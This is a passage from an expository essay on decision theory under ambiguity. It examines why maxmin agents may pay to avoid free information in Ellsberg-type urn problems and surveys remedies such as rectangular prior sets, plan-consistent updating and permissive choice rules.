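- The best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any part of it. Hence max over A\* of V ≥ max over A of V.

The proof requires only that the agent can rank all the plans without cycles and that it values each plan by its payoff in each state. It does not use probabilities or Bayes' rule, so it applies to maxmin agents as well as to Good's. In the two-urn problem, an agent that can bind itself to bet values the urn's name at 0 rather than −1. Good's agent does not need to bind itself, because it will follow the best plan anyway. A maxmin agent that cannot bind itself can choose only among the plans it will follow, and these may not include "choose d whatever I hear".

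Siniscalchi admits that the original problem is poorly suited to showing the benefits of information. A yellow ball pays 10 whether the agent has chosen u or d, so even an agent that can commit to a plan gains nothing from the signal. He therefore changes the payoffs so that d pays 10 only on red, while u still pays 10 on black or yellow. If the agent accepts the signal, it chooses between u and d after "yellow" as well as after "not yellow".

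| After "not yellow" | After "yellow" | Pays 10 on | Lowest value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | Black or yellow | 3.33 |
| u | d | Black | 3.33 |
| d | u | Red or yellow | 6.67 |
| d | d | Red | 0 |

Without the signal, the agent must choose the same act in every case, and the better act is u, worth 3.33. With the signal and the power to bind itself, it can choose d after "not yellow" and u after "yellow". This plan is worth 6.67, so the information is worth 3.33. If the agent cannot bind itself, it will choose u after "not yellow", for the same reason as before, and u after "yellow". That is worth 3.33, the same as having no signal. The information is worth 0 because the agent's later switch from d to u cancels the entire gain.

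In his 2011 paper, Siniscalchi gives a case where part of the gain remains. An agent sees a signal indicating whether some fact is α or β, then wins a prize if it guesses the fact correctly. Every prior assigns probability ε to each of the two cases where the signal is wrong: it indicates α when the truth is β, or β when the truth is α. The two cases where the signal is right share the remaining probability, 1 − 2ε, but the agent has no idea how to divide it between them.

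Let the prize be 100 and ε be 0.05, so that the signal is right nine times in ten under every prior. An agent with no signal has, in the worst case, a 5 per cent chance of guessing correctly, so its position is worth 5. If an agent can bind itself to guess whatever the signal indicates, its position is worth 90 and the signal is worth 85. An agent that cannot bind itself chooses its guess after seeing the signal. If it sees α, the probability that the truth is α could be as low as 0, while the probability of β is at least about 5 per cent, so it guesses β. If it sees β, it guesses α. It is right only when the signal is wrong, one time in ten, so its position is worth 10 and the signal is worth 5.

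Siniscalchi uses the example to show that an agent without commitment may still welcome information. It also makes an awkward exhibit for the choice rule. The agent is certain that the signal is right nine times in ten, and it guesses the opposite every time. (The example does not allow the agent to toss a coin. If it could, it would guess at random with or without the signal and have an even chance each way, so the signal would be worth 0 without commitment.)

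### Protection from one's own reasoning

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They agree that people often have good reason to bind themselves. A player in a game may change what an opponent does by making an irreversible move, and a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes is guarding against a craving he cannot argue himself out of. But the agent with the urn has neither an opponent nor a craving. It has a set of priors and a rule for using them, which it adopted to help it think about an uncertain situation. If the rule will lead it to a choice it considers bad, it can change the rule, so it seems to have no reason to bind itself.

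Siniscalchi considers the comparison with addiction unfair. He replies that the maxmin formula is the theorist's description of what the agent prefers, not something the agent is addicted to. An agent that disliked the formula's consequences could discard the formula instead. He also doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between a craving and a disposition to choose u after learning that the ball is not yellow, since both arise from processes in the brain.

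Siniscalchi's 2011 paper formalizes the desire for commitment using one set of preferences, held at the outset, that ranks whole decision trees. Economists had usually treated consistent planning as a game between several selves, one for each moment of choice, which leaves it unclear what the single person wants. In one example, the agent compares three trees, in each of which it will hear whether the ball is yellow. After "not yellow", the first tree allows only d, the second allows only u, and the third allows either. Suppose the agent prefers the first tree to the second but is indifferent between the second and the third. It would like to end up with d, yet places no value on being able to choose d later, so it must expect to choose u. An observer can therefore infer the agent's later preferences from its present ones, without assuming a second self.

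Siniscalchi turns this into a condition he calls sophistication, under which removing options that the agent will later reject does not change how it values the tree. Under a second condition, an agent that will be indifferent later expects to be able to follow whichever course it prefers now. (In the two-urn problem, where the agent was indifferent at a = 1/4, it would therefore bet, so the name would be worth 0.) The third condition is that inferior options at the first choice do no harm. He proves that an agent whose preferences over plans are complete and transitive satisfies all three conditions exactly when it values every tree by what consistent planning would lead it to do. The theorem covers any updating rule and many kinds of preference besides maxmin.

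The theorem answers the complaint that consistent planning is ad hoc. An agent can follow it in every decision problem without contradicting itself, and an experimenter could measure how much the agent would pay to commit to a plan. But a consistent preference can still be unwise, so the theorem does not answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's question.

### Options the agent will not take

Siniscalchi is right that the refusal does not reveal a dislike of information, as the proof for agents that can bind themselves shows. "Information aversion" is therefore a poor name for the urn agent's behavior. The remaining question is whether the agent should have to give something up to commit to a plan.

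Siniscalchi does hold that rational preferences must not lead to strictly dominated choices, which leave the agent worse off in every state than something else it could have done. He rejects naive choice on this ground, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein do. But suppose that avoiding the signal costs 1 in the original problem. The agent that foresees its switch pays and then chooses d, which gives it −1 on black and 9 on red or yellow. Accepting the signal for free and still choosing d would have given it 0 and 10, so it too is worse off by 1 whatever the colour of the ball.

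The naive agent could have secured the better result with its first choice alone, by taking u at once. To get the better result, the agent that plans ahead would have had to choose d after hearing "not yellow", and it knows that it won't. Whether its payment is wasteful therefore depends on whether an act that it is free to perform, but predicts it won't, counts as one of its options. Siniscalchi holds that it doesn't, and that the agent is making the best of a fact about its future. A critic can reply that this fact is the agent's own choice.

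The critic's reply seems stronger here than against the smoker. A smoker may regard the craving as a defect both before and after it strikes, but the maxmin agent applies the same rule to the same evidence at both times and approves of the rule throughout. If it were free to set the rule aside for one later choice, as Siniscalchi suggests, it would already have the commitment it is paying for. Siniscalchi can consistently answer that the agent will not want to set the rule aside when the time comes, but this means the agent pays to prevent a judgement that will be correct by its own standards when it makes it.

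The trouble comes from combining the Ellsberg choices with consequentialism, so it does not discredit the choices themselves. An agent could make those choices and then stick to d after hearing "not yellow" because d was its plan, and it would have no reason to refuse the signal. Al-Najjar and Weinstein need a separate argument against such an agent, and they offer one about sunk costs. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), an essay in the same journal issue, takes a middle position. It agrees with the critics that existing theories fail to make the Ellsberg choices a rational response to ambiguity, but holds that a rational agent should aim for robust choices, which legitimately depend on context and so break the usual consistency conditions.

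Replacing the prior set with a single prior would also remove the conflict, but the critics do not claim to know which prior to use. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them. An agent persuaded to give up its Ellsberg choices would still have to choose a probability for red without any evidence about how the sixty balls are divided by color.

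## Rectangular prior sets: the condition that removes the problem, and its price

A maxmin agent can keep many priors and still be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist if its prior set has the shape that Epstein and Schneider (2003) called rectangular in *Recursive multiple-priors*. An agent with a rectangular set never loses by receiving free information. But neither urn problem has a rectangular set, and an agent that enlarges its set to make it rectangular has to ignore some of what it knows.

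### Splicing priors

Every prior is the product of the probabilities it gives to the signals and the conditional probabilities it gives to the states after each signal. We can form another distribution by combining the signal probabilities from one prior in the set with conditional probabilities from other priors in the set, possibly a different one for each signal. A prior set is rectangular for these signals if it contains every distribution formed this way.

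In symbols, suppose the signal reveals which of the events E₁, …, Eₙ has occurred, and every prior in C gives each event a positive probability. A splice Q gives a state s in the event Eₖ the probability

Q(s) = P₀(Eₖ) × Pₖ(s | Eₖ),

where P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ are any members of C. The set of all these splices is the rectangular hull of C. It contains C, because splicing a prior with itself changes nothing, and C is rectangular exactly when the hull adds nothing to it.

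A set of priors is not rectangular if even one splice is missing from it. In the two-urn problem, urn X holds only white marbles under one prior, and urn Y does under another. Combining the first prior's probabilities for X with the second's for Y makes the marble certain to be white, but every prior in the set gives black a probability of 1/2. The set for Ellsberg's urn is also not rectangular when the signal is whether the ball is yellow. Under one prior, no ball is yellow, and under another, any ball that is not yellow is black. Splicing them makes black certain, although the agent knows that only thirty of the ninety balls are black.

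Hill suggests a quicker check. For each signal, you group the priors by the probability they give to it and see whether every group yields the same set of conditional probabilities. A rectangular set always passes, but so does the two-urn set, which isn't rectangular, because all its priors give each urn a probability of 1/2 and so fall into one group. The check considers each signal separately, so it misses the link between the agent's beliefs after "urn X" and after "urn Y".

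A set is rectangular if it can be described by separate ranges, one for the signal probabilities and one for the conditional probabilities after each signal, with no constraint linking them. Suppose two people had filled the urns independently, each putting in between four and six black marbles. The contents of X would then give no information about Y, and the set would be rectangular. The bet would be worth 0.6 whether or not the decision-maker learned the urn's name, because there would be no hedge for that information to remove.

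Epstein and Schneider argue that many models in macroeconomics and finance already have this form. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one in each period, and the agent is unsure of the odds. The agent might think that the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 in every period, whatever happened earlier. Any such range, applied in every period, generates exactly one rectangular set.

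### Why rectangularity is enough

Let V(f) be the lowest expected utility of an act f before the signal, and Vₖ(f) its lowest expected utility after signal k under prior-by-prior updating. Recursive evaluation gives f the value

R(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(Eₖ) Vₖ(f).

1. Under any one prior, the expected utility of f is the average of its expected utilities after each signal. If the set is rectangular, the worst signal probabilities and the worst conditional probabilities all occur together in a single member of the set. Hence V(f) = R(f) for every act f.
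2. Suppose the best plan beforehand was to choose f after signal k, but the agent then prefers g. Replacing f with g in the plan raises its value after k and leaves its value after the other signals alone. Every prior gives k a positive probability, so the change also raises R, and therefore V. The original plan was not the best one after all. The agent is therefore dynamically consistent.
3. Let f be the best act without the signal. After each signal k, the agent chooses something worth at least Vₖ(f). The plan it will follow is therefore worth at least R(f), which equals V(f), so the value of information cannot be negative.

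The first step again makes the current value an average of the values after each signal, which Good's proof requires. It also makes consistent planning and recursive evaluation agree, because V and R are equal for every plan.

Epstein and Schneider consider a consequentialist agent whose preferences have the maxmin form at the outset and after every piece of news. They prove that, under some routine conditions, this agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its prior set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. They therefore derive the updating rule rather than assume it. The result covers any finite number of periods and allows payoffs to arrive over time, and an appendix extends it to an infinite horizon. Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker had already noticed, in a special setting, that rectangular sets imply dynamic consistency. Amarante and Siniscalchi later published a simple proof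 in *Recursive maxmin preferences and rectangular priors* (2019).

### Why a smaller set is not enough

Conversely, if a prior set is smaller than its hull, the signal is harmful for some bet. Suppose there are finitely many states, and C is closed and convex but leaves out a splice Q.

1. Because Q lies outside a closed convex set, some bet f has a lower expected utility under Q than under any prior in C. (This is the separating hyperplane theorem.) The expected utility of f under Q is therefore below V(f).
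2. Recursive evaluation combines the worst signal probabilities with the worst conditional probabilities, and Q is only one of the available combinations. So R(f) is no higher than the expected utility of f under Q.
3. Hence R(f) < V(f).

Under recursive evaluation, an agent that already holds f and has no other option values it at V(f) without the signal and only R(f) with it, so the agent would pay to avoid the signal. In the two-urn problem with no limit on the split, for example, Q can be the distribution that makes every marble white and f can be the bet on black. The value of f then falls from 1 to −1.

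With one more option, g, the signal changes which bet the agent ends up with, so a critic of recursive evaluation can no longer dismiss this loss on the grounds that the bet is the same either way. Let g pay slightly more than Vₖ(f) after each signal k, with the same payoff in every state that the signal leaves possible. After any signal, the agent prefers g to f. Before the signal, g is worth only slightly more than R(f), and so less than V(f) if the extra payment is small enough. An agent that follows consistent planning will therefore also refuse the signal, because hearing it means ending up with g.

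For example, suppose urn X holds between four and six black marbles, and the agent can take a sure 0.61 instead of the bet. Without the name, the agent values the bet at 1 and takes it, but with the name it values the bet at 0.6 and takes the 0.61. The information is therefore worth −0.39 under consistent planning, although it was worth 0 when the only alternative to the bet was a payoff of 0.

For a given signal, then, free information is harmless in every decision problem exactly when the prior set is rectangular.

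### The price in the two-urn bet

An agent whose prior set is not rectangular can replace it with its rectangular hull. In the two-urn problem, each urn's share of black still ranges from 1/2 − a to 1/2 + a under the hull, but the two shares can vary separately. The lowest probability of black from an unnamed urn therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/2 − a, and the bet's value falls from 1 to 1 − 4a. Since the agent can still decline the bet, choosing without being told which urn it is has a value of 1 − 4a or 0, whichever is larger.

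| a | Black marbles in X | Without the name, original set | Without the name, hull | With the name, recursive evaluation, either set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 to 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 3 to 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2 to 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match, so the value of information is now 0 in every row. The agent achieves this by discarding the fact that half of the twenty marbles are black. In the bottom row, it turns down a bet with a known even chance of winning because it fears that all twenty are white.

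Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the hull as an enlarged committee of experts advising a government on climate policy. If all the experts prefer one policy, the government adopts it; otherwise it chooses the policy with the best worst case. Bastianello and colleagues add experts on the condition that the larger group keeps the original group's agreed judgements about bets on the signal and about choices made after it, and never reaches a unanimous verdict that the original group would not have reached. Adding as many experts as these conditions allow produces exactly the hull.

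In the two-urn example, one of the new members takes Mr. White's view of X and Mrs. Black's view of Y, and concludes that every marble is white. Mr. White and Mrs. Black both know that this is false, but the new member has a veto and uses it to stop a bet that they both wanted to make.

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, defend the enlargement using an urn with the same structure. It holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. One ball is drawn, and the agent will first hear either that it is red or blue, or that it is yellow or pink. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is blue or yellow has a chance of exactly 1/2 of winning, but after either announcement the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Ceron and Vergopoulos think that an agent who values this bet the same as a sure 1/2 has overlooked the ambiguity that the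 announcement will bring out. With the hull as its prior set, the agent recognizes this ambiguity in advance and values the bet at 0.

They do not simply assume dynamic consistency. One of their main conditions, caution, requires the agent to prefer an act whose payoff depends only on the announcement, unless the evidence favours the alternative after at least one announcement. In their own example, caution makes the agent prefer any sure amount, however small, to a known even chance of winning 1. Anyone who regards the even chance as solid information will find that a good reason to reject the condition.

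### The price in the three-colour urn

For Ellsberg's urn, let t be the probability that the ball is not yellow and p the probability that it is black if it is not yellow. Each can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. In the original set, their product is always 1/3, the known probability of black. The hull lets t and p vary independently, so the probability of black can be anything from 1/9 (when both are 1/3) to 1 (when both are 1).

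| Bet, with a prize of 10 | Lowest value, original set | Lowest value, hull |
|---|---|---|
| On black | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| On red | 0 | 0 |
| On black or yellow (u) | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| On red or yellow (d) | 6.67 | 0 |

The agent now chooses u before any news and still wants it after "not yellow", so hearing the signal does it no harm. Its position without the signal has fallen in value from 6.67 to 3.33, the same as with the signal. The agent still prefers black to red, but its other Ellsberg preference has reversed, as the sure-thing principle requires.

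It is especially hard to accept that an agent using the hull prefers the bet on black to d, although it knows that thirty balls win the first bet and sixty win the second. Bastianello and colleagues report this reversal themselves and quote Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who hold that dynamic consistency is compelling only when ambiguity does not affect the acts being compared. Bastianello and colleagues reply that the expected news adds ambiguity to both bets, and that the new ranking reflects this. But the news will not change how many balls win either bet, and the agent has to choose between them before the news arrives.

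The reversal between u and d occurs for any range centred on thirty red balls, however narrow. Epstein and Schneider use a version in which the number of red balls is between 15 and 45. The hull then puts the probability of black between 1/5 and 5/9, which lowers d from 6.67 to 4.44 and leaves u at 5. They conclude that dynamic consistency itself may be the wrong thing to ask for in such problems, not that the reversed ranking is right.

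### Who bears the cost

The two examples follow a general pattern. The hull is the smallest rectangular set that contains the original, and Bastianello and colleagues prove that it is also the largest set that leaves the signal probabilities and the conditional probabilities unchanged. After a signal, the agent therefore has the same range of beliefs as before and makes the same choices. Learning has the same value as before under recursive evaluation, and may have a lower one under consistent planning. The only other change is that the agent considers more priors when it chooses without the signal, which can only lower its worst case. The hull therefore removes the problem by lowering the value the agent assigns to choosing without the signal, without raising the value it assigns to learning.

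Epstein and Schneider reply that the hull need not describe what the agent believes. They distinguish the distributions that an agent thinks possible from the set that represents its preferences, which also reflects how it reasons about later choices. An agent can be certain that ten marbles are black and still choose as if they might all be white, because it expects to judge each urn separately later. Economists who study robust control often start with all the models within some statistical distance of a reference model. This set is not rectangular, so Epstein and Schneider would use its hull to make choices. They see nothing counterintuitive in the resulting behaviour, but admit that they cannot rule it out.

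This distinction shows that the agent doesn't believe anything false, but it does not make the refused bet any less attractive. The bet is worth 1 under every distribution the agent thinks possible. The agent refuses it because of a forecast of how it would judge a named urn, and that forecast seems irrelevant if nobody is going to name the urn.

### One signal at a time

A set of priors is rectangular only relative to a particular signal. Ellsberg's original set is rectangular if the agent will hear whether the ball is black, since black's probability is fixed at 1/3 and red can have any share of the rest. Epstein and Schneider point out that the hull, which enlarges this set to make the signal "yellow or not" harmless, is not rectangular for the signal about black. With the original set, u is worth 3.33 whether or not the agent will hear this signal. If an agent using the hull will hear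 it, recursive evaluation lowers u's value to 1.11, because u is worth 0 in the worst case after "not black" and black's probability may be as low as 1/9.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whom Ceron and Vergopoulos quote, object that a theory of updating should not apply only where it gives the desired answer and stop applying when the information changes slightly. Building a new hull for each signal partly answers this objection, because the theory then applies to any evidence and any one signal. But the agent's choice between two bets then depends on which news it expects, even when it must choose before any news arrives.

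This dependence also undermines the cure when the agent can decide whether to learn. If it refuses the signal, it will hear nothing, and any set is rectangular for no news. An agent that enlarges its set only for news that it expects would then judge the uninformed bet on the two urns by the original set, at 1. It would value learning the name at the larger of 1 − 4a and 0, so it would be as keen to avoid the name as before. The value of information is 0 only if the agent also applies the enlarged set to the choice it would make after refusing. (Hill defends rectangular sets differently, by arguing that a dynamically consistent agent that is sure which signal it will get must already have one.)

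People who receive different information may be unable to share a rectangular set. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) shows this with a game. Player 1 chooses L, R or O. Player 2 is almost sure that player 1 will choose R, but allows a small probability ε of anything else. If player 1 chooses O, player 2 loses 1 and the game ends. Otherwise player 2 must choose between two actions without knowing whether player 1 chose L or R. The first action yields 0 after L and 101 after R, and the second yields 101 after L and 100 after R.

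Before the game, player 2's worst case is O, which neither action can affect, so it plans to take the first action. When its turn comes, it knows that player 1 did not choose O, and the worst case for the first action is now L. If ε is greater than 1/102, player 2 now takes the first action with probability only 1/102. Replacing player 2's beliefs with their hull makes its plan agree with its later choice. Aryal and Stauber then add a third player, who learns something different about the earlier moves. If players 2 and 3 hold the same beliefs about player 1, and player 3 has separate, ambiguous beliefs about player 2, a set that is rectangular for player 2 leads to one that is not rectangular for player 3.

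Statistics has a similar limit. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* considers an unknown parameter and data whose probabilities depend on it, where every result is possible under every parameter value. It notes that a set of joint distributions cannot be rectangular both for someone who sees the data first and for someone who learns the parameter first, unless there is only one prior. Statisticians often call such sets rectangular without specifying the order.

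### Beyond the maxmin rule

In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) derive generalised rectangularity, which extends the condition to other ways of handling ambiguity. For one signal, it requires that a bet have the same value beforehand as a second bet that pays, after each possible result of the signal, whatever the first bet would then be worth to the agent. For an expected-utility maximiser, this is the ordinary rule for averaging conditional expectations. For a maxmin agent, it is the equation V(f) = R(f). Researchers can test for dynamic consistency from an agent's initial preferences by checking whether any way of valuing the next step satisfies the condition.

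Marinacci and colleagues also show that if an agent has recursive preferences and always prefers a plan that does better in every state, its aversion to ambiguity cannot change when all its payoffs rise by the same amount. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find a similar restriction for an agent that averages over its priors, with extra weight on bad results, instead of taking the worst. If both the signal and what follows it are ambiguous, dynamic consistency and consequentialism can both hold only if the agent's aversion to ambiguity is constant in this sense and its beliefs meet a further condition. Siniscalchi (2011) studies a model with one baseline prior and adjustments for ambiguity, and finds that the adjustments must separate over time. Changing the choice rule therefore does not remove the need for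 a special structure.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps the original plan and its value instead. It finds the least favourable prior, the one under which the best plan does worst, and updates only that prior. It proves that any rule for later choices that agrees with the original worst-case plan must also agree with this method. With the two urns and no limit on the split, every prior that puts the share of black marbles in X between 1/4 and 3/4 is least favourable. An agent that updates any prior strictly inside that range bets on either urn, so learning the name does no harm. But the least favourable prior depends on the options on offer, so an agent with the same evidence but different options may have to update a different prior.

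## Other remedies: new updating rules, permissive choice rules and redrawn decision trees

A rectangular prior set makes free information harmless by lowering the value the agent puts on choosing without the information. Other proposals keep the original prior set and change how the agent updates, how it chooses, or how it describes its decision.

### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, give up consequentialism. Their agent updates in whatever way allows it to carry out its original plan:

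1. Before any news, the agent finds the plan with the highest maxmin value.
2. When the news arrives, it discards enough priors to make the rest of that plan at least as good as anything else it can now do.
3. It conditions the remaining priors by Bayes' rule and applies the maxmin rule to the results.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein test this procedure on Ellsberg's urn by adding an investment. Before the draw, the agent can pay an amount S, which earns it 10 if the ball is yellow. If it does not invest, a yellow ball pays nothing. The agent then hears whether the ball is yellow, and if it is not, bets on black or red for a prize of 10. With S = 3 and x as the probability of red, the plans have these values:

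| Plan | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Invest, then bet on black | 7 − 10x | 0.33 |
| Invest, then bet on red | 3.67 for every x | 3.67 |
| Don't invest, then bet on black | 3.33 for every x | 3.33 |
| Don't invest, then bet on red | 10x | 0 |

The best plan is to invest and then bet on red. But if the agent updated the whole set after hearing "not yellow", the probability of red could be as low as 0. In the worst case, the bet on red would then be worth −3 and the bet on black would be worth 0.33, so the agent would switch to black.

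The priors that make red very unlikely cause the switch, so the agent discards those that give red a probability below 1/6. The remaining priors have x, the probability of red, between 1/6 and 2/3. After "not yellow", the probabilities of red and black both range from 1/3 to 2/3. Both bets are now worth 0.33 in the worst case, so the agent is willing to bet on red as it planned.

The lowest cut-off that works is 1/6, and it only produces a tie. Siniscalchi describes one version of the rule more explicitly. The agent first finds the priors under which its plan is at least as good as every other plan. It then calculates the lowest value of the rest of the plan after the news under any of these priors, and keeps every prior in the original set that gives at least that value. Siniscalchi also reports a range of 1/6 to 2/3 for this example, but his steps keep only the priors from 1/3 to 2/3. With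 that narrower range the agent strictly prefers red, which is worth 2 in the worst case.

An agent that always carries out its best plan does as well as one that can commit to it, so free information never has a negative value. In the two-urn problem, the best plan is to accept the bet whichever urn the coin picks. After hearing "urn X", the agent discards the priors under which less than a quarter of X's marbles are black. The bet's lowest value is then 0, the same as declining, so the agent is willing to bet. It does the same for Y after hearing "urn Y", so hearing the name doesn't leave it worse off.

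However, these are hard to defend as beliefs. The urn's name carries no information about its contents, yet the agent concludes that the named urn, whichever it is, cannot be nearly all white. If the agent had planned to bet on white, it would have concluded that the urn cannot be nearly all black.

### Beliefs that depend on money already spent

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the investment example to make a similar objection. If the investment costs 4 instead of 3, investing and betting on red is worth only 2.67, so the agent keeps its money and plans to bet on black. When it hears "not yellow", it has no reason to discard any priors. An agent that spent 3 therefore thinks red has a probability of at least 1/3 and bets on red, while an agent that refused to spend 4 thinks the probability could be 0 and bets on black. Both heard the same news about the same urn, and the payoffs of the two bets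 differ in the same way for both agents.

The objection applies beyond this updating rule. Any agent that makes the Ellsberg choices and keeps to its plans will switch bets in this way at some value of S, provided that subtracting the same amount from every payoff never reverses its preferences. (If it does reverse them, sunk costs affect the agent's choices even more directly.) Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that ignoring sunk costs is one of the first lessons in economics, and they doubt that a rational agent could justify doing otherwise.

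Siniscalchi replies that the cost of investing only determines which plan is best. If investing cost nothing, an agent that had invested would still bet on red and one that had not would still bet on black. The two agents differ in the prize for a yellow ball, which neither can win any longer. Giving up consequentialism means letting forgone prizes affect choices, so he regards the complaint as a statement of taste.

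Even so, he thinks the drawback is too serious, and gives an example without any costs. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red, and the rest are yellow. One ball is drawn. The agent may stop and get nothing, or continue and learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent receives a fixed amount. If not, the agent bets on black or red for a prize of 1.

- If yellow pays 0, the best plan is to bet on black. Every prior supports this plan, so the agent keeps them all. After "not yellow", the probability of red could be anything from 0 to 1/2.
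- If yellow pays 1, betting on red is one of the best plans, since it wins on exactly 60 balls. (Betting on black ties with it in the worst case, but allowing slightly more red balls breaks the tie.) An agent that adopts this plan can keep only the prior with 30 balls of each colour, so after "not yellow" it is certain that red has a probability of 1/2.

The agent has the same evidence in both cases but faces ambiguity in only one. Ellsberg held that ambiguity depends on the quality of the agent's information, and most economists since have followed him. Under the new rule, it also depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. Siniscalchi adds that this problem is specific to ambiguity. An agent with a single probability distribution can give up consequentialism without changing its view of which events are more likely, even if it does not maximise expected utility.

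This objection is harder to dismiss than the one about sunk costs, because it does not rely on a rule of thumb from another subject. The agent could avoid it by updating its whole set of beliefs and following its plan anyway. It would then admit that it is acting against its current worst-case judgement, a conflict that pruning the beliefs hides.

Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give algorithms for the rule in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* and describe them as easy to implement, even though the update depends on the available payoffs or the original plan. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other models of ambiguity, including some based on regret. It also notes that Epstein and Schneider use a stronger notion of dynamic consistency, so they have to limit the events on which their agent updates.

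### A more permissive choice rule

Bradley and Steele keep prior-by-prior updating and consequentialism but drop the maxmin rule. Under their non-dominated-set rule, which others call maximality, the agent rules out an option only if another option has a higher expected utility under every prior. The agent may choose any remaining option.

In the two-urn problem, an agent that has not heard the urn's name must bet, because every prior favours betting. Once the agent hears "urn X", Mrs. Black, who thinks all the black marbles are in X, still wants to bet, but Mr. White wants to decline. The agent may therefore do either, and it may also do either after hearing "urn Y".

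This makes it harder to decide whether to hear the name, since the agent cannot predict what it will do afterwards. Bradley and Steele's solution is to let each prior give learning a set of values, one for each way the later choices might go. Mrs. Black's values are:

| Later choices | Expected utility for Mrs. Black |
|---|---|
| Bet on X, decline on Y | 1.5 |
| Bet on both | 1 |
| Decline on both | 0 |
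| Decline on X, bet on Y | −0.5 |

Under a given prior, one option then ranks above another only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest value. Paying δ to avoid the name is worth 1 − δ. For any δ below 1.5, this lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so Mrs. Black ranks neither option above the other. The agent may either hear the name or pay to avoid it.

Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires an agent to refuse free information:

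1. Take any prior P in the set. After each signal, some act is best under P. No other act can beat it under every prior, so the agent may choose it.
2. One way the later choices might go, then, is that the agent chooses P's best act after every signal. By Good's theorem, P values this at least as highly as the best act without the signal.
3. The highest value P gives to learning is therefore at least as high as any value it gives to refusing. So P does not rank refusing above learning.
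4. The same is true of every other prior, so the agent may always learn.

A payment for refusing only strengthens the argument.

### Whether permission is enough

Bradley and Steele began with the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but replaced it with the weaker principle that an agent should never be obliged to avoid free evidence. They argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors can guarantee more than this. Such a rule must give up either the independence axiom or a complete ranking of options. Wakker showed that giving up independence leads to cases in which the agent must refuse information. The non-dominated-set rule gives up the complete ranking instead, so it can permit the agent either to accept the information or to refuse it.

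But the weaker principle does not explain how paying could ever be sensible. A maxmin agent would pay any amount below 1 to avoid hearing the urn's name, whereas the new rule lets an agent pay up to 1.5. An agent that pays 1.4 and then bets expects to lose 0.4 under every prior, although it could have heard the name for free, declined the bet and lost nothing. The rule allows this because Mrs. Black cannot rule out that the committee will decline on X and bet on Y. A stricter way of comparing sets of values might lower the 1.5 limit, but Molinari notes that the existing ways of extending such rules to a series of choices all permit some payment.

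The rule also does little to restrain an agent inclined to refuse information. In the two-urn problem, an agent could use the worst case to choose among its permitted options at every step. The agent would then pay to avoid learning the name, just as a maxmin agent does, without breaking the rule. The rule doesn't explain the Ellsberg choices either. A bet on black is worth 3.33 and a bet on red is worth between 0 and 6.67, so the agent may choose either.

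Bradley and Steele therefore answer the objection that having many priors can force an agent to refuse free evidence. But anyone who thinks that paying to avoid evidence is always a mistake will still want a rule that forbids it.

### Trusting one's informed self

Molinari looks for another sense in which agents with many priors value evidence. He suggests that an agent values evidence if it defers to its informed self, treating the beliefs it would have after learning as an expert's. For an agent with one prior, this is equivalent to never paying to avoid free evidence.

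The usual test of deference is matching. If you suppose that the expert gives an event probability s, you should give it that probability too. An agent with many priors fails this test in the painted-coin example. It knows that after the toss it will give heads every probability between 0 and 1, so matching would require it to give heads all those probabilities now, even though it knows the coin is fair.

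Molinari therefore replaces matching with two weaker principles, Strong and Weak Total Trust, and proves that agents who update prior by prior satisfy both, assuming that every prior gives every state positive probability. Some agreement between present and later judgements can then survive. For example, if every updated prior will favour a certain bet whatever the signal, then every prior favours it now, because its present value under any prior is an average of its later values. With the painted coin, the updated priors will disagree about the bet, so the agent has no unanimous later judgement to defer to.

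As Molinari acknowledges, this is a weaker way of valuing evidence than never paying to avoid it. His principles concern beliefs and don't depend on how the agent chooses. The maxmin agent that would pay almost $5 not to see the coin satisfies both principles, because it trusts its informed self's beliefs even though it pays to stop that self from choosing.

### Redrawing the decision tree

Hill keeps the maxmin rule. He applies dynamic consistency only to the news an agent expects, so he thinks critics have drawn the wrong decision tree.

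His example is an investor in a company that is testing its only drug. The result will be regular with probability 1/3, and otherwise good or bad with unknown probabilities. The three results correspond to black, red and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. As before, u pays 10 if the result is regular or bad, and d pays 10 if it is good or bad.

Suppose the investor expects to hear that the result is bad, to hear that it is not bad, or to hear nothing. She would prefer u after "not bad" and d after hearing nothing. Because her later preferences disagree, dynamic consistency does not determine which she should prefer now. Hill gives hearing nothing a probability of 2/3 and the report "bad" a probability between 1/12 and 1/6. Averaging the worst cases then gives d a value of 5.28 and u 3.89. She has the Ellsberg preferences and is dynamically consistent about the news she expects.

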